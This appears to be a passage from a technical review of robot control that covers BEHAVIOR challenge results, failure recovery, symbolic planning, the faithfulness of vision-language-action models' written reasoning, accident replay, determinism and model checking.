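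One reason may be that the stages were poor. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), a team of the 2025 winners and new teammates, checked the equal-time stages against human annotations of the tasks. In 57% of the stages, no single step filled more than half of the time, and the stage boundaries were no closer to real step boundaries than random ones would have been. The team replaced the 1,093 equal-time stages for the 100 tasks with 413 stages based on the annotated steps.

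A correct stage prediction doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow it. In a book-packing task, the new stage predictor was right, but the policy still sometimes reached for the books before putting the box in place. A planner with the precondition "the box is in position" would have ruled that action out.

### Recovering from mistakes

The retry calculation assumed that a robot can start a failed step again. Robots rarely learn to do this from demonstrations, because the recordings in sets like BEHAVIOR's contain only successful runs. The 2025 winners often saw the robot miss an object, close its empty gripper and never open it again, since no recording showed a person reopening the gripper after a miss. The winners added a handwritten rule, described in Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, that opens a fully closed gripper because it has probably caught nothing.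 The robot then usually tried again, since the recordings did include open grippers near objects. The later version of the rule exempts stages in which people close the gripper on purpose, such as pressing a button.

This is a small piece of symbolic reasoning inside a learned system. It works by returning the policy to the states it was trained on, which reduces *k* in the bound above.

The team also tried to teach recovery, with modest results. For the radio task, they generated scripted recoveries that started from actual failures, and success rose from about 50% to 60–75%. For setting up a coffee station, they used the DAgger idea, restoring the simulator to moments of failure and having a person take over. Adding 70 such corrections to the training data raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.367 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.131).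 Larchenko and colleagues think that recovery data helps mostly when a policy has had too little training, and they couldn't produce enough of it for 100 tasks.

Training on more varied tasks seems to help policies recover from mistakes, even without any recovery examples. The team's 2025 policies for single tasks made no attempt to recover, but the 2026 policy, trained on 100 tasks, often does. In one trial, it picked up a beetroot it had dropped and continued. In another, it put a trash bin down too early, then dropped a can into the bin without first picking the bin up again, as it usually would. This is probably because a state that looks like a mistake in one task is an ordinary starting point in another.

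HELM adds an explicit check before each action. A small network estimates how likely the proposed action is to lead to a failure within five steps, and if the likelihood is high, the robot tries to return to an earlier saved state. Zeng and colleagues tested this in simulation by moving an object up to 5 cm or flipping the gripper's state partway through a task. Plain OpenVLA recovered in 12.3% of these trials and HELM in 54.2%. A version of HELM that continues from the disturbed state instead of returning to a saved one recovered in 38.7%. The last figure is more relevant to real robots, because they can't undo some physical changes, such as spilled water.

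Detecting failure from outside the policy didn't clearly help in BEHAVIOR. Larchenko and colleagues had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitor the cameras and call GPT-6 Astra for short recoveries when progress stopped. Two monitored runs of one task scored 0.67, against 0.17 for the policy alone, but in one of those runs Astra never acted. On two tasks that required attaching one part to another, all eight monitored trials scored zero. After each recovery, control returned to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

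### BEHAVIOR in 2026

The second competition was larger and stricter. According to BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), it had 100 tasks in seven simulated settings, with 20,000 human demonstrations totalling 1,950 hours. The organisers stopped each trial at 1.5 times the average human duration, down from twice that in 2025. They rank entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end. Full success requires all of them. These are the top results on trials that the teams had not seen, from the official 2025 leaderboard and from He and colleagues' copy of the 2026 one:

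| Entry | Tasks | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 1st in 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| The North Star, 1st in 2026 | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| IF1001 (He and colleagues), 2nd | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| Cyber, 3rd | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| Anyverse, 4th | 100 | 32.0% | 0.498 |
| Autolab, 5th | 100 | 30.9% | 0.495 |
| XYRobot, 6th | 100 | 28.9% | 0.484 |

On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1% of the public trials. The 2025 winner had completed 11.2% with more time per trial, so the improvement doesn't come from easier new tasks. He and colleagues' system is a world action model, and they report a large gain from switching to it from π0.5.

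Even so, the best entry failed more than half of its trials. The 413 stages average about four per task. If all stages were equally hard and independent, completing 48.2% of tasks in full would mean succeeding at about 84% of stages, and completing 95% would require almost 99%.

The simple formula misleads most because stages aren't equally hard. Robot Learning Collective found in 2025 that long duration was not in itself a fundamental obstacle, and that the tasks the robot never completed usually contained one tricky step, often one that human operators also found difficult. If a task has 49 steps with a 99% success rate and one with 30%, it succeeds 18% of the time. Making the 49 easy steps perfect would raise that to 30%, while raising the hard one to 90% would bring it to 55%. Scores on individual tasks fit this pattern. The system built by He and colleagues picked up trash and stored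 honey successfully in all 30 trials of each task but never cleaned a trumpet or made a pizza. Other systems struggle with some of the same tasks. In a separate set of public trials, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports no full successes in ten attempts at canning food or cleaning a patio, which the system built by He and colleagues completed once each in 30.

Larchenko and colleagues, whose 2026 entry came ninth, labelled the causes of failure on ten tasks in both years. When a trial failed for several reasons, they divided it among those causes. Full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing steps in the wrong order decreased from 13.0 to 6.7, and falls from 7.2 to 4.5. Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate grasping and placing, rose from 29.8 to 32.2. The robot now gets past more of the early problems, so it reaches more of the difficult grasps.

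This differs a lot from HELM's count, in which memory was the biggest category. The policies, tasks and labels are different, so neither count measures how robots in general fail. But the BEHAVIOR labels suggest that a better plan or better memory would fix only a minority of the remaining failures in that system.

Some of the ordering errors came from the training recordings. Human operators had often kept moving after completing the task, and the team believes that learning from those final seconds taught the 2025 policy to stop before it had finished. In 2026 they cut the recordings off at the moment of success, but they also introduced the new stages, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

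A policy can also fail because of a single unfamiliar detail. The team's score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten 2026 trials, the bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 cm below its position in every demonstration. The tray's position can't be the whole explanation, because the other three trials also scored zero.

Inconsistency accounts for many of the remaining failures. He and colleagues' system averaged 40.9% full success on the public trials, but 79.5% when they took the best result for each trial from all their past evaluations, including ones with different settings. So for most trials, some version of the system had completed the task at least once. The 2026 rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge forbid assembling a submission this way, and a robot in a house can't choose its best run afterwards either. But the gap suggests that many failures come from variation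 between runs and settings rather than a fixed limit on what the robot can do, and reliable detection and retries should reduce such failures.

Agents that practise before the test have made progress on tasks where imitation fails. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practise on training versions of a task, where it could save the scene, attempt one part repeatedly and compare its movements with a person's. It then controlled the robot from start to finish in the evaluation. On 14 tasks its average Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the learned policy. The comparison favours Astra because the team picked tasks on which the policy was weak. A typical Astra trial also ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars. Astra's failures were mostly imprecise movements, but it also sometimes repeated actions without progress when a task looked complete but wasn't. *Scaling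 Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that practised for 128 episodes per task. It reached an average Q-score of 0.465 on six tasks from 2025 on which earlier entries had made little progress.

### How plans fail over time

These failure counts all come from learned policies, so they don't show how often symbolic robots fail in comparable ways. The mechanisms that make symbolic robots fail are clear, though, and they differ from drift.

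Planning handles some of the situations above well. In one of Larchenko and colleagues' examples of an ordering failure, a robot arrives at a closed fridge with an object in each hand. The demonstrators always opened the fridge first, so the policy has nothing to imitate. A planner with the correct facts and an operator for putting things down doesn't need an example. It will find a plan that frees one hand, opens the fridge and picks the object up again. The number of steps already taken doesn't matter, because the search starts from the current state.

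The robot's record of the current state is also the weak point, because each fact was true when recorded but becomes less likely to be true over time. If people have a 1% chance of moving any given object in a store room each day, a remembered location has a 74% chance of being right after 30 days. A plan that relies on five such locations has only a 22% chance of having all five right, since the probabilities multiply as they do for steps. Looking again corrects the record for objects in view, but not for the contents of a closed cupboard. OntoAgent's precondition checks are therefore only as good as its last observation, and HomeBody's saved images can also go out of date.

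If the robot does notice that a step has failed, it can plan again, but it can get stuck in a loop. Suppose a drawer is jammed. The robot pulls, the camera shows that the drawer is still closed, and the planner receives the same facts as before. A deterministic planner returns the same plan, and the robot pulls again. The retry rows in the table don't apply here because the attempts aren't independent. Whatever stopped the first will stop the second. The usual solution is to record a new fact after a failure, such as "drawer 2 is stuck", so that the planner has to look for another plan. Limiting the number of attempts also works, as long as another program decides what to do when the robot reaches the limit.

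A noisy sensor can produce a different loop. If the vision system classifies a cup as clean from one angle and dirty from another, the robot may carry it back and forth between the shelf and the sink. Each plan is correct for the facts the planner received, and no step fails, so a limit on failed attempts doesn't stop the loop. Someone has to program the robot to detect when it keeps returning to the same states, or to require several consistent observations before it changes a fact.

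Finally, the planner may find no plan at all, either because the robot has done something irreversible, such as letting glue set on the wrong part, or because the world has reached a state that needs an operator nobody wrote. This is easier to deal with than drift, because Soar or a complete planner can detect it and call a person. But the robot is still in the middle of a task, and stopping may not be safe. If it has just lifted a pan of hot oil, for example, the engineers need to have prepared a way to put the pan down that doesn't depend on finding a new plan.

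## Tracing a decision back to its reasons

When a robot delivers the wrong part, someone has to find out why before they can fix the problem. They can look up the facts and rules in a symbolic system, but a learned policy has none, so its developers use substitutes such as written reasoning and tools that read a network's internal state. The explanations these produce can be convincing even if they have no influence on what the robot does. The most informative experiments therefore change the explanation and check whether the action changes with it.

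### The thermostat, step by step

Oruganti and colleagues published a detailed account of how OntoAgent processed the overheating engine. At each step, an inspector can open the entries in the right-hand column.

| What OntoAgent does | Stored facts and rules behind it |
|---|---|
| Turns the mechanic's sentence into a formal statement: a human describes a problem, which is that the engine overheats | The concepts for describing a problem, overheating and engine, and the only engine in the situation model |
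| Adopts the goal of diagnosing the fault | An entry that makes overheating a symptom of malfunction, and a role description that makes the assistant responsible for helping with diagnosis |
| Reports a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat, with a value of 0.5 for each | A script ("search ontology for causes; report") and the causal links it follows |
| Finds that the thermostat is old | The ship's maintenance log |
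| Accepts the order for a new thermostat and opens a fetching plan | The formal request, including an allowed range for the part's age, and the fetch script |
| Pauses the plan and asks what the part looks like | The precondition that its features be known, the gap in the situation model, and the metascript for asking a teammate |
| Issues `SEARCH(stores-zone, thermostat)` | The mechanic's answer, the location in episodic memory, and the script's choice of command |

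OntoAgent could use either of two commands to send the robot to the store room. With WAYPOINT, the robot drives to a stored position, and OntoAgent would have to spot the part in the incoming data and order a stop, probably after the robot had passed it. With SEARCH, the faster lower layer looks for the part and stops the robot. The script records which layer is responsible for this, so an inspector can check that too.

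The program computes the command from these entries, so they cause the action. If an engineer deleted the causal link between thermostats and overheating and ran the program again, the diagnosis should no longer include the thermostat.

### What the trace leaves out

The trace starts from the sensor data and can't establish whether that data was correct. The robot recognised objects by their printed markers. If someone had stuck the thermostat's marker on a fuel filter, the robot would have delivered the filter, and the log would have recorded a perfect match between the features OntoAgent required and those it received. An inspector would need the camera image to discover the mistake.

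An inspector can also find a rule without learning why its author wrote it that way. OntoAgent's diagnosis counts a thermostat as faulty if its state of repair is below 0.7. The inspector can easily find that number, but needs the author or good notes to learn why it isn't 0.6. Missing entries are even harder to notice. Engines also overheat because of low coolant or a failed pump, but if the ontology lacks these causes, the log looks as complete as if someone had ruled them out.

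The thermostat job involves only nine remarks between the mechanic and the robot, but a Soar agent running at Laird's 50 milliseconds per cycle can make 72,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to read as they happen. After an accident, an inspector can search a structured log for every decision that used a particular fact, which helps if they already suspect that fact. Oruganti and colleagues consider traceability a prerequisite for accountability in safety-critical work, but they don't report testing whether a mechanic or supervisor could spot an error in the transcript in time to prevent harm.

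The trace also ends at the command sent to HARMONIC's lower layer, which can use learned policies and vision-language-action models (VLAs) as skills. The reasons for an order to pick up a part may therefore be well documented, while the order is carried out by a network that produces no comparable record.

### Written reasoning

Some VLAs generate a few sentences about the scene and their next move before they output an action, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. For example, a driving model may generate a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian and then a path that stops. But the part that computes the path usually receives the camera images as well as the text, so it can produce that path without using the text.

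*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Under its strict definition of faithfulness, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the reasoning text, the path must turn right. Checking that text and action agree isn't enough, because a policy can compute the action from the images and write matching text alongside it. An annotator compared two versions of a driving model on 200 samples and found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

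In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the stated decisions of four driving VLAs affect their planned paths. They rewrote each decision, generated a new path for the same scene, and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the change produced by a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then compared these shifts with those caused by blanking the cameras. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 responded most consistently to changes of meaning, with shifts 14% to 19% as large as those from blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION generally responded more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision.

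Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text described the path. When AutoVLA's text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. This test may be too harsh, because a car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right. Alpamayo 1.5's text had more effect on the car's movements than AutoVLA's but described sideways movements badly. AutoVLA's text described its movements well but had little effect on them, so an investigator who checked only whether text and path agreed would trust its explanations too much.

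Correcting a model's reasoning can still improve its driving. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate network trained to predict, from the images and the words so far, how likely a line of reasoning was to turn out correct. When the predicted likelihood was low, the program favoured words that raised it. This increased the share of correct reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0%, according to an AI judge. On the 300 simulated clips where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the recorded drive, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Because these clips were chosen for their large deviations, some improvement would be likely on any second run. But the largest deviation also shrank by 5.9% on average over all 888 clips, where this selection effect doesn't arise. The driving policy itself hadn't changed, so the text must have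 had some influence.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) examined whether models that reason better also drive better. It found no correlation between a model's accuracy on questions about causes in a scene and the accuracy of its paths. But with ten driving models, the study could have detected only a strong correlation.

### When the text moves a robot arm

Karnik and colleagues applied the same correction to DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm and writes new reasoning before every ten movements. Its statements about whether the gripper held something went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, but its success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 simulated episodes. Without the correction, the fingers moved in the announced direction within the next ten movements after only 9.0% of statements announcing a grasp or release. That figure probably exaggerates the problem,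 since a robot may announce a grasp while it is still reaching for the object. But when the fingers did move, they moved in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) got a large effect from the same model by using tasks in which the image doesn't reveal the goal. All ten tasks take place in one scene, so the robot needs words to tell whether to turn on the stove or, say, move a bowl. The researchers swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes of each combination.

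| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Taken from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered more than half of the success lost to the wrong instruction. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene narrows down the goal, wrong names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

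These results are consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning mainly for information that the images don't supply. The cameras already show whether the gripper is empty, so correcting a sentence about it adds little. An investigator would therefore need to know whether changing a sentence changes the movement for that model and kind of task, since a sentence that sounds sensible may have had little effect.

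Developers can also make a robot's actions depend on its written plan. *Do What You Say* (Karnik et al., 2025) describes a system that keeps the plan fixed and selects candidate actions that follow it.

### Reading and changing a network's internal state

Researchers can also bypass the text and read the network's hidden layers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, did this with OpenVLA, which they connected to the cognitive architecture DIARC. At every time step, each of 33 layers produces a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe turns it into symbolic facts:

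*ŷ* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

The function σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, so *ŷ* contains a probability for each fact, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the gripper is holding the bowl". Training adjusts only *W* and *b* and leaves OpenVLA unchanged. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers for facts about both objects and actions. DIARC receives the facts while the robot works, which would let it detect contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and in a drawer. Afterwards, a user can move a slider to go back through the images and facts.

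The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues used 50 successful runs in which the robot always put a bowl on the plate and everything except two bowls started in the same place each time, which they acknowledge made the facts much easier to predict. They removed facts that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, but a probe that always output "false" would still be right 98% of the time about a fact that is true 2% of the time. An investigator also needs the probes to work when the robot is failing, and the data included no failed runs.

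Even a perfect probe would show only that the network contains the information. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether OpenVLA uses it to choose actions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that all five VLAs it studied encode the instruction internally. Yet one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96% of tasks in one simulated set when its instruction was blank. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that in Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the internal activity that represents direction words differs from the activity that affects movement.

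To test whether an internal state causes a robot's behavior, researchers have to change that state. Grant and colleagues describe earlier work in which fixing the values of chosen neurons altered a robot's speed and how high it lifted objects. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses the features in advance, so its readings and changes can be compared with known values.

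Grant and colleagues replaced much more of a model's internal activity at once. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and wrote it into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the path of the recorded task. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

Overwriting so much activity at every step is close to playing back a recording, so π0.5's result isn't very surprising. A test on a physical arm is more informative. The researchers moved a block 10–15 cm from its position during the recording, and in all 50 runs the arm went to the old position and closed on whatever block was there, or on empty air. The activity seems to encode a place more than an object. This gives an investigator a good general possibility to check, that someone had moved the part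 from its usual place, but it doesn't identify the reason for a particular decision.

Attempts to name a model's internal activity can also miss information the model needs to act. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activity as many features, only a few of them active at a time, which people then try to name. Grant and colleagues found 79 concepts this way. One version of the autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but when they put the reproduction back into the model, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The reproduction had averaged out the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

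### Checking whether a memory mattered

An investigator may suspect that a robot opened the wrong drawer because its memory was out of date. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such claims by rerunning the same task with a changed memory and counting how often the outcome switches between success and failure. If the robot uses a stored fact, replacing that fact with a different one should change the outcome more often than replacing its record with another that contains the same fact.

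They tried this on a learned memory in a simulated task that involves remembering a colour, with 388 pairs of runs for each change.

| Change to the memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% |
| Smallest possible numerical change | 11.9% |
| Different record, same colour | 13.1% |
| Different record, different colour | 14.2% |

The memory clearly affects what the robot does, but there is little sign that the colour stored in it matters. The task wasn't a sensitive test of this, because the robot saw the colour again before choosing and its success rate was close to chance. Some of the changes in behaviour may also come from the procedure for installing an altered memory, which wasn't used for the exact copy.

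In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, a robot sees where an object is and later has to open the right drawer when all of them are closed. A simple scripted program reads explicit records and picks the drawer, and π0.5 carries out the movement. When tested alone, the program changed its decision in all 401 cases when the recorded fact changed and in none when it stayed the same. In a separate set of 202 cases, using the records raised task success from 39.1% to 74.3%. With the records, the robot chose the right drawer every time, so all the remaining failures came from the movement. An investigator could trace the choice of drawer to a record because an explicit program made that choice.

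### What an accident investigator needs

After an accident, an investigator has to establish what data the sensors delivered, what the program had stored, what it decided, what the motors did and what people nearby were doing, all on a single timeline. The investigator also needs the exact software version, including the network's weights. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry a recorder for sensor data and internal states, modelled on aircraft flight recorders.

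A decision log is a compact record that the program writes as it runs, and people can read it without rerunning the software. But it contains only what the designers chose to record, and a learned policy's written reasoning may have had no effect on the action. In a replay, the investigator feeds the recorded inputs back into the same software. They can then change one input, such as blanking out the label on a box, and see whether the robot still chooses that box. For learned policies, this test identifies causes more dependably than reading the log.

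Replaying a decision requires the images, joint positions, instruction, memory and any random numbers the policy used. In the earlier example of reaching round a cup, the starting noise alone determined which side the arm passed on. If the recorder left out the noise, the investigator can repeat the decision with many random draws, which shows how likely the mistake was but not why it happened that day. Storing three uncompressed images of 224 by 224 pixels twice a second takes about 3 GB an hour, so storage is a minor obstacle.

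Reproducing a whole run is harder than reproducing one decision. In two of Luo and colleagues' simulated studies, exact repeats changed no outcomes (0 of 388 and 0 of 400). But when they replayed identical instructions to test how repeatable the drawer task's movements were, about 27% of outcomes changed. If an investigator changes the inputs and the robot moves differently, the remaining recorded images no longer show what it would have seen, so the investigator needs a simulator or a physical reconstruction.

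For the mislabelled fuel filter, the investigator could use the log to find the step where OntoAgent matched the part, and see the wrong marker in the camera image. A replay with the filter's true features would confirm that OntoAgent would have rejected it. If a VLA had brought the same filter, the investigator could test whether the label influenced its choice. If the label had no influence, they would have to keep changing other parts of the image until the choice changed, without a list of facts to guide the search.

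## Determinism, testing and certification

An investigator can replay a decision only if the software gives the same output the second time. Oruganti and colleagues write that OntoAgent's reasoning is deterministic, so one verified run is enough to characterise how the system behaves in a given scenario. They consider this necessary for safety-critical work. Whether one run is enough depends on what the scenario includes, because a computer's output can depend on more than its sensor data and stored facts.

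### Where variation comes from

| Source of variation | Example | How engineers can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | π0 builds each movement from random noise, and Soar by default picks at random between equally rated operators | Fix the random numbers, or add a rule for ties |
| Server batching | A language model on a shared server rounds its sums differently when the server is busy | Use software that always adds in the same order |
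| Thread timing | Two programs on one robot exchange messages, and the order of arrival varies | Run them on a fixed schedule |
| Time-limited search | A planner returns the best plan it has found after five seconds | Limit the number of states it examines instead |
| Sensor noise | Two photographs of the same shelf differ slightly | Better sensors reduce it, but nothing removes it |

Server batching is the least obvious of these. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the number of other people using the server affects the rounding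 in each person's answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that this is the main reason language models' answers vary. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication on the same processor gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

Rounding differences can change a language model's output even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next token and so should repeat itself exactly. Thinking Machines sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In a language-model planner,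 the same kind of rounding difference could change which of two drawers the planner chooses if the model rated them almost equally. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics processors also changes the answers, and that in models that reason at length, a tiny early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

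Engineers can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines switched to software that adds in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports identical outputs from a second serving program, and identical curves from two separate training runs. A VLA on a robot's own processor is an easier case, because it handles one request at a time and the batch size never changes. With the starting noise, hardware and software version fixed, it should compute the same movements from the same images.

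A symbolic robot can also behave differently from one run to the next. A planner with five seconds to search examines fewer states when another program is using the processor, so it may return a different plan or none. Python by default randomises string hashes each time a program starts, so a planner that loops over an unordered set of facts may try them in a different order and choose a different one of several equally short plans.

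Timing is the more serious problem for HARMONIC, because its two layers run asynchronously. If OntoAgent used WAYPOINT to fetch the thermostat and its order to stop came 0.2 seconds later than last time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would stop 20 cm further on, even with the same facts and rules. Using SEARCH avoids this, but that is a result of the script's design rather than of determinism. One verified run shows how the system behaves in a scenario only if the scenario specifies when each message arrives.

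### Nearly the same input

Since a real robot's input hardly ever repeats exactly, its response to slightly different inputs matters too. A function *f* is stable if, for some modest constant *K*,

‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *K*‖*x* − *x*′‖

for all inputs *x* and *x*′ that the robot may encounter. The 8-inch rule from the Soar example is deterministic, but it isn't stable near the limit. A policy that adds a random millimetre to every movement is stable in practice but not deterministic, and for most jobs it would be the better of the two.

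A small change in the wording of an instruction can affect whether a learned policy succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO's simulated tasks. It turned on a stove in all 50 trials when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in 2% of trials when it was "switch on the hot plate". With another pair, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. The older π0 did 44 percentage points better on one task when "Pepsi" was changed to "pepsi". Fixing the random numbers would make the robot fail on "hot plate" in the same way each time, without making it less sensitive to wording.

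Watts and Cui found these extreme cases by searching for them. When a language model rephrased tasks from the training set in ordinary ways, π0.5 still succeeded 93.6% of the time. Deliberately convoluted wording cut success on trained tasks from 97% to 47%. On tasks outside the training set, success was about 50% whatever the wording. This consistency isn't reassuring, because Watts and Cui suspect that the policy responds to words only where training has taught it to, and a policy that ignores an instruction will also be unaffected by its phrasing.

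Other models have the same weakness. In *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), world action models placed a mustard bottle to the right of a box in 20 of 24 runs when given one description of the arrangement, but in only two when given an equivalent one. The gap between equivalent descriptions averaged 12.2 points across three models and many starting positions. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that paraphrases caused failures in three VLAs, although the models' predicted movements still contained detectable traces of the right task.

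Watts and Cui's remedy is partly symbolic. A language model read the results of many phrasings and wrote a short list of rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A second model then rewrote each new instruction according to the rules before the robot moved. This raised π0.5's success on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and made no difference on other tasks. Changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 points on the few test phrases that contained those words.

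A system like OntoAgent should do better here by design. If its dictionary links both words to one concept, the system processes them identically after that step. If the dictionary lacks "hot plate", the system fails on the word every time, but it can detect that the word is missing and ask about it. Nobody has tested these expectations in the way π0.5 was tested.

### What clean trials can show

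Suppose a robot fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently. The chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

The approximation holds for large *N* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *N* the full formula is necessary.

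| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five trials without a failure, a common number in robot demonstrations, are therefore compatible with a robot that fails almost half the time. Chavan and colleagues' 25 successes out of 25 with surgical instruments are compatible with a failure rate of one in nine. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes ten minutes, that is 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous running. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials.

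The formula applies to both symbolic and learned robots, and it assumes that the trials resemble the work the robot will do. Three thousand fetches in a tidy store room provide no bound for an untidy one. Determinism can also make a trial count misleading. A deterministic program given the same recorded input 3,000 times produces the same result each time, so the test covers only one situation. If a policy samples its movements, repeating the input at least measures how often it fails in that situation.

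Determinism makes faults repeatable. When a test fails, engineers can run it again, find the cause, change the program and confirm that the same input now gives the right output. A fault that appears once in 200 runs is much harder to fix, because a few clean runs after a change would be likely even if the fault were still there. But repeating known faults doesn't help engineers find situations that nobody has tried.

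Symbolic systems are also easier to retest when the software changes. Retraining a network can alter any of its outputs, so strictly speaking the earlier trials don't apply to the retrained network. An engineer who corrects one rule can use the logs to find which earlier tests used it, and those are the obvious ones to repeat. The engineer still has to check that the corrected rule doesn't apply in situations where the old one didn't.

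### Proving properties of a program

Some properties can be proved instead of sampled, most simply by plan validation. A small program takes the starting facts, the operators and a finished plan, applies the actions one by one, and rejects the plan if a precondition fails or the goal is false at the end. This takes far less time than finding the plan. The validator would catch a bad plan from a buggy planner, a person or a language model, so the planner doesn't have to be trustworthy and the guarantee isn't exclusive to symbolic planners. Oruganti and colleagues acknowledge that a language model combined with an external plan checker gains a soundness guarantee, but object that such systems don't diagnose faults or monitor their own knowledge.

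Validation covers one plan. Model checking covers every run of a program that could occur, by working through all the states it can reach. As an example, take a much simplified program for fetching the thermostat. Three facts describe its situation: what is in front of the gripper (nothing, the right part or a wrong part), whether a stored fact called "matched" is true, and what the robot is holding (again nothing, the right part or a wrong part). That makes 18 states at most. The robot can compare the part in view with its description, which makes "matched" true if they agree. It can grasp whatever is in view if "matched" is true. Between any two of its steps, a person may put something else in front of it. The property to check is

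G ¬holding(wrong part)

where G means "at every moment of every run" and ¬ means "not". The checker finds a run that violates the property:

1. The right thermostat is in view, and the comparison makes "matched" true.
2. A colleague swaps it for another part.
3. "Matched" is still true, so the robot grasps the wrong part.

The fix is to set "matched" to false whenever the object in view changes. Before any grasp, the corrected program can reach only four states, and it can grasp only in the one where the right part is in view and "matched" is true. The property therefore holds in every run, including those no tester would have thought of.

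The proof rests on two assumptions about the sensors: the comparison never accepts a wrong part, and the camera reports a swap before the gripper closes. The mislabelled fuel filter would break the first assumption, so the proof wouldn't cover it. Similarly, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, who developed a model checker for agents with explicit beliefs and goals, verify what the agent chooses given its beliefs and leave other methods to check whether those beliefs are true.

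Even so, such a proof reduces testing. Engineers no longer need to run thousands of complete fetches to find out whether the program ever skips the comparison. They can test the comparison alone by showing the camera 3,000 wrong parts. If the comparison accepts none, the 3/*N* rule bounds its error rate at about one in a thousand for parts of that kind.

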